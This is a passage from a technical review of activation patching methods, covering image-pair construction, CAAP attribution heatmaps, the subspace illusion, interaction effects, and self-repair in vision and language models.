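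The image pairs come from a dataset that Nauen, Moser and colleagues built in *ForAug* (2025) to train classifiers on objects pasted onto new backgrounds. Their four-step process separated the object from the background in 1,274,557 of ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images.

1. Grounded SAM, which finds and outlines objects named in a text prompt, looks for the labelled class and its broader category, such as "a sorrel, a type of horse". Broader categories can add further candidates, up to three outlines per image.
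2. An inpainting model, either LaMa or Attentive Eraser, removes the outlined region and fills the gap with plausible background.
3. Six image classifiers help to choose the best outline.
4. The procedure discards a background if the inpainting model had to fill 80% or more of it, which eliminates about 10% of the backgrounds.

The third step uses the score

$$\log p_{\text{fg}} + \log(1 - p_{\text{bg}}) + 2\log\big(1 - |q - 0.1|\big)$$

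Here $p_{\text{fg}}$ is the average probability that the classifiers assign to the correct class when shown the object on plain grey, $p_{\text{bg}}$ is the same average for the filled-in background, and $q$ is the object's size relative to the background. The score favours outlines that enclose the evidence for the class, but it also favours objects about a tenth the size of the background.

These two preferences can conflict. Suppose one outline has $p_{\text{fg}} = 0.9$, $p_{\text{bg}} = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$, and a larger one has $p_{\text{fg}} = 0.9$, $p_{\text{bg}} = 0.05$ and $q = 0.3$. They score −0.46 and −0.60, so the procedure keeps the first, although the classifiers still give the class a 30% probability after inpainting. Such remnants are tolerable in training data, but in activation patching they make the corrupted run partly clean and tend to shrink the measured effects. Researchers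 who reuse these pairs should check that the class score really drops on the inpainted image.

The outlines are mostly good. On ImageNet's validation images, an average of 91.0% of an outline's area lay inside the box human annotators had drawn around the object. Two of the failures Nauen and colleagues describe matter for patching. When the label names part of a larger object, such as a bell cote on a building, the outline often covers the whole object, so the comparison removes more than the labeled part. When an image contains several instances of the class, the outline may miss some of them, so the supposedly corrupted image still shows the class.

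### What an inpainted background leaves in

Comparing an image with a perfectly inpainted copy cancels out the background's contribution, even though classifiers rely on backgrounds. Nauen and colleagues tested an ordinary ViT-B on objects pasted into the centre of filled-in backgrounds. When the objects were 56 pixels in size in a 224-pixel image, the model classified 37.9% correctly on their original backgrounds and 14.0% on random ones. For 112-pixel objects, its accuracy was 64.7% and 46.3%. A head that detects savannas may help the model recognise zebras, yet its measured contribution will be close to zero if the replacement activation comes from the same savanna without the zebra. That result is correct if the researcher wants to know how the model detects the animal, but misleading if the question is why the model predicted "zebra".

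The same issue affects the circuits that Żukowska and colleagues found. They restricted the model to a few clean connections and let all the others carry activations from the inpainted image, which still contains the savanna. A small circuit may therefore reach high accuracy partly because the connections outside it still supply evidence from the background. With a white image as the replacement, the circuit would have to carry that evidence itself and would probably need more connections.

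Żukowska and colleagues also argue that connections carrying background cues have the same activations in both images, so the search favours connections that process the object. Activations for the background are exactly the same only in the embedded image. From the first layer onwards, attention can change a background token by mixing in information from patches where the zebra used to be.

For models that answer questions about images, *V-SEAM* (2025) describes editing a single attribute, object or relation, then patching the attention and MLP outputs. This kind of edit is closer to swapping one word in a sentence. If only the colour of a car changes, for example, the comparison leaves out everything else about the car.

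### Exact pairs in a counting model

Huang and Chang avoided inpainting by drawing their own images. Their vision transformer, a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned to count, processed black shapes that line up with its grid of patches, so every patch is either entirely black or entirely empty. A square fills one patch and a rectangle fills three, so removing a rectangle changes exactly three patches. The images with and without the rectangle are about as closely matched as two sentences that differ by one word. The dataset has 100 images for each count from 1 to 10.

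The table lists their patching results alongside the accuracy of their linear probes. The patching results are for a square and a rectangle, and the corrupted image lacks the rectangle. "Flips" means that the patch changes the model's answer to the answer for the other image.

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching the rectangle's positions | Flips | No flip | No flip |
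| Patching the square's token | No flip | Flips | No flip |
| Patching the class token | No flip | No flip | Flips |
| Probe accuracy on object tokens | Low | Rising | Above 90% |
| Probe accuracy on the class token | Low | Above 90% | Above 90% |

The pattern is the same in both directions. For example, in early layers, replacing the rectangle's patches with the empty patches from the corrupted run lowers the answer from 2 to 1.

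The second row matters for every method that uses image pairs. The square looks the same in both images, so the row shows that identical pixels don't guarantee identical activations, even in a perfect pair. With inpainted photographs, the tokens of an untouched background may also carry information about the missing object.

Tests with larger counts show how partial that information is. Huang and Chang took a clean image with a rectangle and three squares, and a corrupted image with only the rectangle. Patching the rectangle's tokens raised the answer from 1 to 2 in layers 6 to 8 (numbered from zero) and had no effect from layer 9 onwards. Also patching one square's token raised the answer to 3 in layers 6 and 7, but only to 2 in layer 8. Patching the tokens of two squares along with the rectangle's never raised it to 4. In another pair, the clean image had a rectangle and two squares, and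 the corrupted one had only the squares. Patching both squares' tokens raised the answer from 2 to the correct 3 in layers 6 to 9.

To explain the mismatch with the probes, Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing to the class token in the middle layers, so it revises whatever a patch puts there. By the final layers, attention has stopped reading from the object tokens. They call this explanation preliminary.

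Part of the mismatch may arise because the probe has to choose among ten counts, whereas the patch only has to change the model's answer from 1 to 2. A token that encodes only whether an image has more than one shape could be enough for the patch to succeed but not the probe. Training a probe only to separate images with one shape from images with two would make the comparison fairer.

### Patching into a blank image

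*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) uses a white image as the replacement to find which parts of a photograph support a given class. Its method, CAAP, puts the activations from a small region of the photograph into a run on the white image.

1. Run the model on the white image and save the activations at every layer. One run serves for all photographs.
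2. Run the model on the photograph and save its activations too.
3. Choose a patch. In every layer up to $\lceil 2L/3 \rceil$, where $L$ is the number of layers, use the photograph's activations for the three-by-three block of patches centred on it. Use the white image's activations for all other patches.
4. Let the class token compute its way through the layers, drawing on this mixture. After the last patched layer, let the tokens in the block compute as usual as well.
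5. Record the score for the class, and repeat for every patch to get a heatmap.

CAAP keeps the patch tokens outside the block at their values from the white image all the way to the output, so the inserted activations cannot change them. Information from the block can reach the class token directly, and later heads and MLPs can process it there, but it cannot travel through other patches. The score therefore lies between a direct contribution and a total effect.

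Step 3 as written takes one forward pass per patch. Izadi and colleagues reduce this to a single pass by giving each patch its own copy of the class token. Each copy attends to the photograph's activations inside its block and to the white image's activations elsewhere, and the copies do not attend to one another.

They stop patching at two thirds of the layers because what tokens attend to changes with depth. Through the early layers, tokens attend increasingly to other patches of the same object. This preference peaks in the middle layers, after which tokens attend increasingly to the background. Intermediate depths also gave the best heatmaps when they varied the last patched layer.

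The cut-off limits the mixing but doesn't prevent it. In a 12-layer model, the method patches layers 0 to 7, but in layers 6 and 7 the counting model's tokens already carried information about other shapes. A bright spot in a CAAP heatmap therefore means that the tokens there hold evidence for the class, some of which may have come from elsewhere in the photograph.

### How well CAAP ranks patches

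Izadi and colleagues tested their heatmaps by deletion and insertion, using 500 images per dataset. Deletion replaces pixels with a constant value, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and tracks the class score. Insertion starts with a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so a larger difference between the areas under the two curves is better.

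The table gives insertion minus deletion on ImageNet for CAAP and the best competing method. ViT-CX scores patches by their effect on the output, and Libra IxG+ uses corrected gradients. The last column shows a simpler baseline that pastes the same three-by-three block of pixels onto a blank image.

| Model | CAAP | Best rival | Pasted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.75 | 22.79 (ViT-CX) | 13.88 |
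| CLIP-L/14 | 41.52 | 30.97 (Libra IxG+) | 31.47 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 36.98 | 28.51 (ViT-CX) | 29.62 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.28 | 35.77 (Libra IxG+) | 31.17 |

CAAP leads by 8 to 11 points on three of the models. On DeiT3, Libra IxG+ leads by 2.5 points, entirely because of its higher insertion score (69.49 against CAAP's 64.84). On a set of unusually hard photographs, CAAP does slightly worse than RISE, which hides random parts of the image.

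The comparison with pasted pixels shows how much CAAP gains by patching inside the model. Izadi and colleagues list lower differences for this baseline, between 10.63 and 22.16, but those don't match their separate insertion and deletion scores, so the last column uses the difference between those scores instead. By this measure, CAAP gains about 17 points on ViT-L but only 2 on DeiT3. For DeiT3, pasting pixels already provides most of what the heatmap shows.

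Five kinds of blank image (black, white, average-coloured, noisy and blurred-noise) gave similar insertion and deletion scores. However, both tests use only the order of the patches, which would stay the same if a replacement raised every patch's score by the same amount. The similar scores therefore don't show that a head's contribution would be equally stable. The tests also use their own replacements, a constant colour and a blur, and a model's response to those affects the scores.

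Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that their mixture of two runs doesn't follow the usual distribution of activations. They believe that vision transformers tolerate this well, and they cite CAAP's lower scores on convolutional networks to suggest that those networks tolerate it less well. Their results only partly support this. Insertion scores were mostly lower on convolutional networks, but insertion minus deletion was between 42.11 and 49.24 on four of them, higher than on any of the four transformers in the table.

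### Activations that no image produces

An unnatural mixture of activations can activate parts of a model that stay inactive on real images. Suppose a head writes $a$, the rest of the stream carries $b$, and a neuron in a later MLP outputs $\max(0, a + b - 3)$. On every real image, either $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, or $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, so the neuron outputs 0. Patching $a = 2$ into a run with $b = 2$ makes it output 1. If the neuron raises the zebra score, the researcher will conclude that the head supports "zebra" through this MLP, although that route never operates on a real image.

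*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that mixing two natural activations can easily produce an unnatural one. Suppose that a class's activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, the points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. With enough pairs, mixing coordinates also produces points outside any other shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

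They also measured the problem for three methods that edit activations in language models. In each case, the edited activations differed more from natural ones than two sets of natural activations differed from each other. They stress that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong, because the harm depends on the claim. If the next weight matrix $W$ ignores a direction $v$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so an unnatural amount of $v$ cannot affect its output. An edit is dangerous when it activates a hidden pathway that happens to confirm the hypothesis, or when it changes behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure.

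Freezing greatly reduces this danger for direct contributions, because only the final normalisation and the output matrix receive the altered stream, and neither contains dormant neurons. The Diffusion Steering Lens is an exception, since it multiplies the difference by 100 and passes the result to an image generator. The danger is greater for total and indirect contributions, because every later submodule processes the mixture.

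As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term, the counterfactual latent loss, to the training objective of methods that learn which part of an activation to exchange. It penalises differences between edited activations and natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, it reduced the divergence without making the edits less accurate. A version that applies only to the directions that matter for behaviour helped edits to generalise in small synthetic tasks. Grant and colleagues present this as a first step. Ordinary activation patching has no training objective, so the term cannot be added to it. A researcher can still choose image pairs that differ as little as possible, which keeps the mixture closer to both runs.

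### The subspace illusion

Some experiments patch only an activation's component along one direction, to try to isolate a single feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that such a patch can have a large effect on the output even when the submodule does not have that effect in the unmodified model.

Two numbers are enough to show how. Let an activation be $(x, y)$, and let the output equal $y$. The first number is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but the output ignores it. The second would affect the output, but it is 0 for every image. Now patch the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a cat, $(1, 0)$, into a dog, $(-1, 0)$. The two activations differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patched activation is

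$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

Patching along the direction raises the output from 0 to 1, so the direction appears to switch the model between dogs and cats. Patching the whole activation gives $(1, 0)$ and leaves the output at 0. The results differ because patching along the direction turns a difference between the animals in a coordinate that the model ignores into a change in a coordinate that otherwise never varies.

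Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in a language model that had to complete a sentence with the right name. Patching one direction in the eighth MLP layer lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching that layer's entire hidden activation raised it by 8%. The illusion also occurred with subspaces of 100 dimensions.

Comparing the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole activation is therefore a useful check, but it is not conclusive. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a direction Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than the whole activation, which can happen legitimately if other parts of the activation counteract the feature. The size of the edit does not reveal the problem either, because patching along one direction never moves an activation further than replacing it entirely. In the example, the patch moves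 the activation by $\sqrt{2}$, and a full replacement would move it by 2. Wu and colleagues have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

These demonstrations come from language models, but the arithmetic also applies to images. The illusion is mainly a risk for directions that a researcher finds by optimising their effect on the output. In the example, the average difference between cats and dogs is $(2, 0)$, which contains none of the dormant number. Żukowska and colleagues subtracted average differences of this kind to counter typographic attacks. Patching a submodule's whole output also avoids the illusion, although the output can still form an unnatural combination with the rest of the stream.

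### Testing a range of replacements

A result that holds for one replacement may fail for another that is only slightly different. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan tested this on circuits in small image classifiers. They define a circuit $C$ as robust to patching if

$$\big\lVert f_C(x \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f(x) \big\rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in \mathcal{H}(\mathcal{Z})$$

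Here $f$ is the full model, $f_C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit fixed at the values $\alpha$, and $\delta$ is the permitted error. The set $\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{Z})$ contains every value that the components outside the circuit can take when the input varies over a continuous region $\mathcal{Z}$. Sampling cannot check infinitely many values, so the check uses software that proves bounds on a network's output.

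The table gives the percentage of circuits found using zeros or averages as the replacement that also met the stricter condition.

| Images | Found with zeros | Found with averages |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.4 | 33.3 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 58.0 | 55.7 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38.0 | 40.5 |
| TaxiNet (camera views for taxiing aircraft) | 57.1 | 63.3 |

When the search enforced the condition, every circuit met it, and the circuits were about the same size as those found without it. On CIFAR-10, they averaged 65.6 components, compared with 65.1 for circuits found by replacing activations with zeros and 64.1 for those found by replacing them with averages. The fragile circuits therefore failed because the search had tested only one replacement and kept the wrong components, not simply because they were too small.

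The condition is strict because a circuit fails if even one value in the range is bad. A circuit that fails may still work for almost every replacement a researcher would try, so these percentages don't measure how often circuits break in ordinary use. But the network produces every $\alpha$ in the range for some input, so these failures are harder to dismiss than failures on zeros.

Enforcing the condition took about 90 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with a fraction of a second for the ordinary search, and current verification software cannot handle models as large as most vision transformers. A test that needs less computation is to find a circuit with one kind of replacement and run it again with others. For a zebra circuit found with inpainted photographs, the researcher could fill the remaining connections with activations from a white image, and then from photographs of unrelated scenes.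 If accuracy falls sharply in both cases, the circuit was probably relying on the savanna background.

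## Interaction and compensation between components

Noising and denoising a submodule with the same two images can give very different scores. The difference between the scores is the interaction, which measures how much the submodule's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved what determines its size in a transformer and measured it in GPT-2 and several other language models.

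### Interaction as curvature

Treat everything after the submodule as a single function $\Psi$. Its input is the residual stream at the point where the submodule writes, and its output is the outcome, such as a logit difference. Between the corrupted and the clean image, the submodule's output changes by a vector $\delta_M$ and the bypass changes by $\delta_B$. If $z'$ is the stream in the corrupted run, $\Psi$ receives $z' + \delta_M$ when the researcher denoises the submodule, $z' + \delta_B$ when she noises it, and $z' + \delta_M + \delta_B$ in the clean run. These four points are the corners of a parallelogram, and the interaction is

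$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar H\, \delta_B$$

Here $\bar H$ is the Hessian of $\Psi$, the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. The Hessian measures how the slope of the outcome in one direction changes as the stream moves in another.

The proof uses the fact that both experiments add up the slope along $\delta_M$, denoising with the bypass corrupted and noising with it clean. Their results differ by how much that slope changes as the bypass moves along $\delta_B$, which the mixed second derivative determines. In the earlier example with $Y = 2b + 3m + 4bm$, this derivative is 4 everywhere and both changes have length 1, so the interaction is 4. It therefore stayed at 4 when both variables went from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, although the pure effects changed.

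The formula requires $\Psi$ to be twice differentiable. Softmax, layer normalisation and GELU (the activation function in the MLPs of a standard vision transformer) all meet this requirement.

The interaction is zero if the submodule or the bypass does not change between the two images. It is also zero if $\Psi$ is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, however far apart the images are. Otherwise its size is at most

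$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\; \|\delta_B\|\; \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

where the last factor is the largest curvature on the parallelogram. Because the bound multiplies the two changes, bringing the images closer together shrinks the interaction faster than it shrinks the effects themselves. If $b$ and $m$ in the example go from 0 to 0.5, the pure indirect effect falls from 3 to 1.5, while the interaction falls from 4 to 1.

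This is a reason to prefer small edits to photographs. Changing the colour of a car should produce less interaction than painting out the car, and much less than replacing the whole photograph with noise.

### Noising and denoising scores in GPT-2

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of GPT-2 small by noising score and again by denoising score. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical. In the name-completion task, the model has to end a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary".

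| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.996 |
| Name completion, with the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Predicting a later year | 0.513 |
| Name completion, with unrelated names | 0.509 |

Agreement was even lower in larger models, down to 0.15 for name completion in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for predicting a year in GPT-2 XL.

They attribute the pattern to the similarity of the paired prompts. That explanation fits the top two rows, where the prompts differ very little. It fits the year task less well, because the corrupted prompt there only replaces the last two digits of the start year with 01. The formula multiplies the change in activations, which can be large even when the change to the input is small.

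A rank correlation also weights every head equally, including the many whose effects are close to zero and whose order hardly matters. The results for individual heads are more informative. The next table gives them for the name-completion task with unrelated names, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. L9H9 stands for head 9 of layer 9.

| Head | What it does | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
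|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Writes the right name | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | Writes the right name | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L10H7 | Writes against the right name | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the highest denoising score of all 144 heads but only the twelfth-highest noising score. L9H6 ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising, so a researcher who only noised it would conclude that it harms the model's performance. Denoising, in contrast, understates the contribution of L5H5, which helps to detect that a name occurs twice. This information is only useful if other heads use it. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name for those heads to act on, so restoring L5H5 alone has almost no effect.

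Some benchmarks for circuit-finding methods would not reveal these interactions. Researchers often test the methods on small transformers compiled from computer programs, because the correct circuit is known. These models store each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the effects of different components mostly add. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs, so a method that does well on them may still do badly on a trained network.

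### Interactions within groups

Measuring every head separately does not predict what happens when several are patched together. For two components $A$ and $B$, noising both changes the outcome by

$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(\{A, B\}) = \mathrm{NIE}(A) + \mathrm{NIE}(B) + \mathrm{xINT}(A, B)$$

where $Y(\varnothing)$ is the outcome of the clean run and $Y(\{A, B\})$ the outcome with both components noised. The last term, the cross-interaction, is the amount by which either component's noising effect changes once the other has been noised. It is positive if each matters more without the other, as when two components do the same job, and negative if each matters less.

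Two MLPs in GPT-2 small interact positively in the year task. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects.

Negative values are typical of components that work in series. In the name-completion task, nine heads detect the repeated name, and four later heads use this information to steer the model away from predicting that name. All 36 pairs of an earlier and a later head had a negative cross-interaction, because the earlier head's output to the later head has no effect once the later head is removed.

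A group of more than two components has an interaction term for every subset of two or more. The name-completion circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 has 26 heads, so it has over 67 million such terms. A vision transformer the size of ViT-Base has 12,090 pairs of submodules, not counting larger groups.

Cross-interactions can make it less damaging to remove more of the model. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads was less damaging on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

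### The Hydra effect and self-repair

A head can also look unimportant because later components make up for its absence. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. As the model completed 1,209 factual sentences, they ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its activations with those from other sentences. They compared every later layer's direct contribution to the predicted word before and after the ablation.

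"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" measured how much the score of a language model's predicted word fell when a layer was ablated. The score was expected to fall by at least the layer's direct contribution, since the ablation might also disrupt later layers, but for most layers and sentences it fell by less. In one example, after the attention layer in layer 18 was ablated, the one in layer 20 contributed more than before. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLPs, which lowered the predicted word's score in the intact model, lowered it less after an ablation. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

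If a layer contributes 1.0 directly and later layers restore 0.7 when it is ablated, the measured effect of the ablation is only 0.3. This model shows such compensation even though it was trained without dropout, which researchers had suspected was the reason models learn it.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tests single heads on ordinary text and defines self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is ablated and the logit falls by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair is thus the total effect of the ablation minus its direct effect, which makes it an indirect contribution that opposes the direct one. The freezing procedure can therefore measure it in any vision transformer.

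They found self-repair in several families of language models, but it was incomplete and varied widely from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect barely predicted the result of the ablation. They think circuit searches often work despite this, because a few components matter far more than the rest and remain detectable even when later layers partly compensate for their removal. Searches are more likely to miss borderline components and those that later layers replace completely.

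Part of the repair requires no later component to respond. If $S$ and $S'$ are the final normalisation's scale before and after the ablation, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then with everything else fixed

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the scale by 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is $+0.20$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by only 0.31. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough. Zero ablation tends to shrink the stream most, which is another reason to avoid it.

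### Counterweights and backups

Some later components constantly counteract an earlier one, and removing the earlier one ends that effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of a word the model is already about to predict. Ablating the three heads that write the correct name leaves these two with less to suppress, and they account for 39% of the self-repair. Other heads respond by attending more to the names themselves.

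Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is opposition of this kind. They studied four language models that judge statements as true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. They moved these core neurons in steps from their value on the statement towards their value on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and measured the contribution of later units at each step. If a unit switches on only when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. They found straight lines instead:

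$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 at the core's normal value and −1 at the opposite one, and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of the coupling between the core and unit $r$. Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the core. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range.

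Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict. Replacing one neuron's value with another natural value may barely change the length of the residual stream, whereas ablating a head that strongly supports the right word removes a vector that points in the same direction as much of the rest of the stream. A bigger concern is that most of Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from one task, and from units whose weights already linked them to words about truth and falsity. However, on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach also followed the law, and all seven opposed the signal the experiment varied.

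A counterweight that cancels a fixed fraction of a head's output compensates for the head without causing any interaction. Suppose a head writes $h$ and the bypass carries $b$, both 0 on the corrupted image and 1 on the clean one, and only the head and one later component affect the score. A counterweight writes $-0.7h$, whereas a backup writes $\max(0, b - h)$, which makes up the difference whenever $h$ is below $b$.

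| Later component | Head's direct contribution | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Noising and denoising agree in the counterweight case, and both understate the head's direct contribution. In the backup case, denoising gives the full value, while noising gives zero. L9H9's scores, +2.575 from denoising and +0.294 from noising, look more like the backup case, and a purely linear counterweight could not produce them.

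Even so, a negative interaction does not prove that a head is a backup. Wang and colleagues had labelled several GPT-2 heads as backups for the three heads that write the correct name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one of these backups, L10H2, became much more important after they ablated the three heads. Its noising effect rose from +0.05 to +0.31, but its interaction was only −0.07. L10H10 had a stronger negative interaction, −0.37, but did not respond to the ablation.

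### Evidence from vision models

No published study seems to have measured self-repair in a standard vision transformer by comparing heads' direct contributions with their total effects. The closest evidence comes from CLIP, where Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the gap between neurons' total and second-order effects to self-repair. Takatsuki and colleagues also use the Hydra effect to explain why ablating some heads with recognisable pictures barely changed the embedding, but they did not test for it.

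Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, measured group effects in image classifiers with a related architecture, which combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks that process the patches in sequence. In the smallest model, ablating all six attention blocks lowered ImageNet accuracy by 20.6 percentage points, nearly seven times the sum of the six individual losses. Ablating all six Mamba blocks lowered it by 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum. Of the 66 possible pairs of blocks, nine interacted significantly, and for all nine, removing both blocks lowered accuracy by more than the two individual losses combined.

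Any set of large disturbances might compound like this, so Kousar and Zia added a control. They applied changes of the same size at the same places but shuffled the channels, which destroys the relation to what the blocks had computed. Shuffling all the attention blocks this way caused a loss of 7.8 points, 2.5 times the sum of the individual losses. Much of the extra damage to the group therefore depends on what the blocks computed. For pairs, the control accounted for most of the extra damage, and only one of the four strongest pairs clearly exceeded its shuffled version.

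They also tested DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, but removed only one attention layer at a time, so the test cannot reveal interactions between layers. In the first layer, the shuffled change reduced performance by 10.1 points, while the real ablation reduced it by only 1.4. The damage from an ablation evidently depends heavily on the direction of the change as well as its size.

Accuracy can exaggerate interactions because it changes only when the top prediction does. Suppose the correct class's logit leads by 2.0 and ablating each of six blocks lowers that lead by 0.5. Ablating any one block causes no error, but ablating all six does, even though their effects on the lead add exactly. The same threshold applies to the shuffled controls, so it cannot explain the whole difference. Repeating the experiment with logit differences would show how much the threshold matters.

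Results for vision-language models need the same caution. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) describes heads that favour the answer expected from general knowledge over the one shown in the image. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 such heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases ablating any single head was not enough to change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Individual ablations still moved the logit margin by between 0.2 and 1.7, so many small effects adding together could explain the result without any compensation.

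### Diffuse effects in vision encoders

Single heads can also seem unimportant because a model spreads information over many components. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* gives a clear example in three vision-language models that answer questions such as whether one object is to the left or right of another. The clean and corrupted images show the same two objects with their positions swapped. The researchers denoised each head of the vision encoder at all image positions and measured how much of the clean answer this restored, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

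No encoder head scored above 0.025 in Ministral3 or InternVL3.5, or above 0.05 in Gemma3, excluding Gemma3's results for front and behind, where its accuracy was at chance. But patching the encoder's entire output restored between 0.98 and 1.0, so that output contains nearly everything the language model needs.

The researchers suggest that the encoder spreads spatial information across its tokens. This is plausible, but the scores have at least two other possible explanations. Each encoder has around 400 heads, so if their effects are additive, an average score of 0.0025 would total 1. Alternatively, the heads may depend on one another, like L5H5 in GPT-2, whose clean output restores almost nothing by itself. Noising the same heads would help distinguish these explanations, because it would reveal a head that matters only when the others are working.

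The comparison with the encoder's whole output is also uneven, because that output includes the MLP outputs and the embedded patches, which already differ between the two images. Patching heads one at a time leaves both at their corrupted values at the start, so even patching all the heads together might not restore the answer. Patching all the heads at once, and then all the MLPs, would show how much each group contributes.

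The language half of these models shows a strong group interaction. In Ministral3, ablating the seven most influential of its 832 heads removed over 90% of the preference for the right answer. Ablating all the other heads instead removed practically all of it. The two losses add up to about 190% of the effect, so the cross-interaction is about −90%. The seven heads are necessary but depend on the others for their input.

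### Why direct contributions nearly add

The curvature formula suggests that freezing later submodules removes most of the interaction. This is an inference from the mathematics, and no experiment on vision transformers appears to have tested it. With every later head and MLP frozen, their outputs become constants. All that remains of $\Psi$ is a sum, the final normalisation and a multiplication by the output matrix. If the researcher also saves the scale $\sigma$, the remaining function is

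$$\Psi_{\text{frozen}}(z) = \frac{w \cdot (z + c)}{\sigma} + k$$

where $c$ is the sum of the frozen outputs, $w$ is the direction that raises the logit difference and $k$ is a constant. This is affine, so its second derivatives are zero and there is no interaction. McGrath and colleagues use the same fact when they show that a language model's logits are linear in the layers' outputs at a fixed scale.

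A head's direct contribution is then the same for noising and denoising, so its two total effects differ only in their indirect contributions. In the backup example above, the head contributes 1 directly in both cases, while its indirect contribution is 0 under denoising and −1 under noising. Direct contributions of several heads also add without cross-interactions, so a researcher can sum them over a group.

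The scale has to be the same in both directions, because dividing by each run's own scale creates an interaction that comes only from the normalisation. Recomputing the scale after each patch also leaves some curvature. Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30% suggests that this curvature can be considerable for a head with a large output, at least in language models.

Heads can depend on each other even though their direct contributions add up at the output. If an early head supplies the information that a later head writes, the sum of their direct contributions cannot predict the effect of ablating the early head during the forward pass.

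Testing the inference on a vision transformer would take fairly little compute. For a model the size of ViT-Base, two passes save the activations for a pair of images, and 312 more give every submodule's total effect in both directions. Direct contributions need no further passes. If the inference holds and the scale is recomputed throughout, the difference between a submodule's two total effects should almost equal the difference between its two indirect contributions.

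### Removing interaction or reporting it

Researchers who want a score to describe one component have good reason to remove the interaction, because a score that changes with the rest of the model describes the component poorly and may not apply to other images. They can reduce the interaction by, for example, denoising instead of noising, choosing closer pairs of inputs, or measuring only direct contributions.

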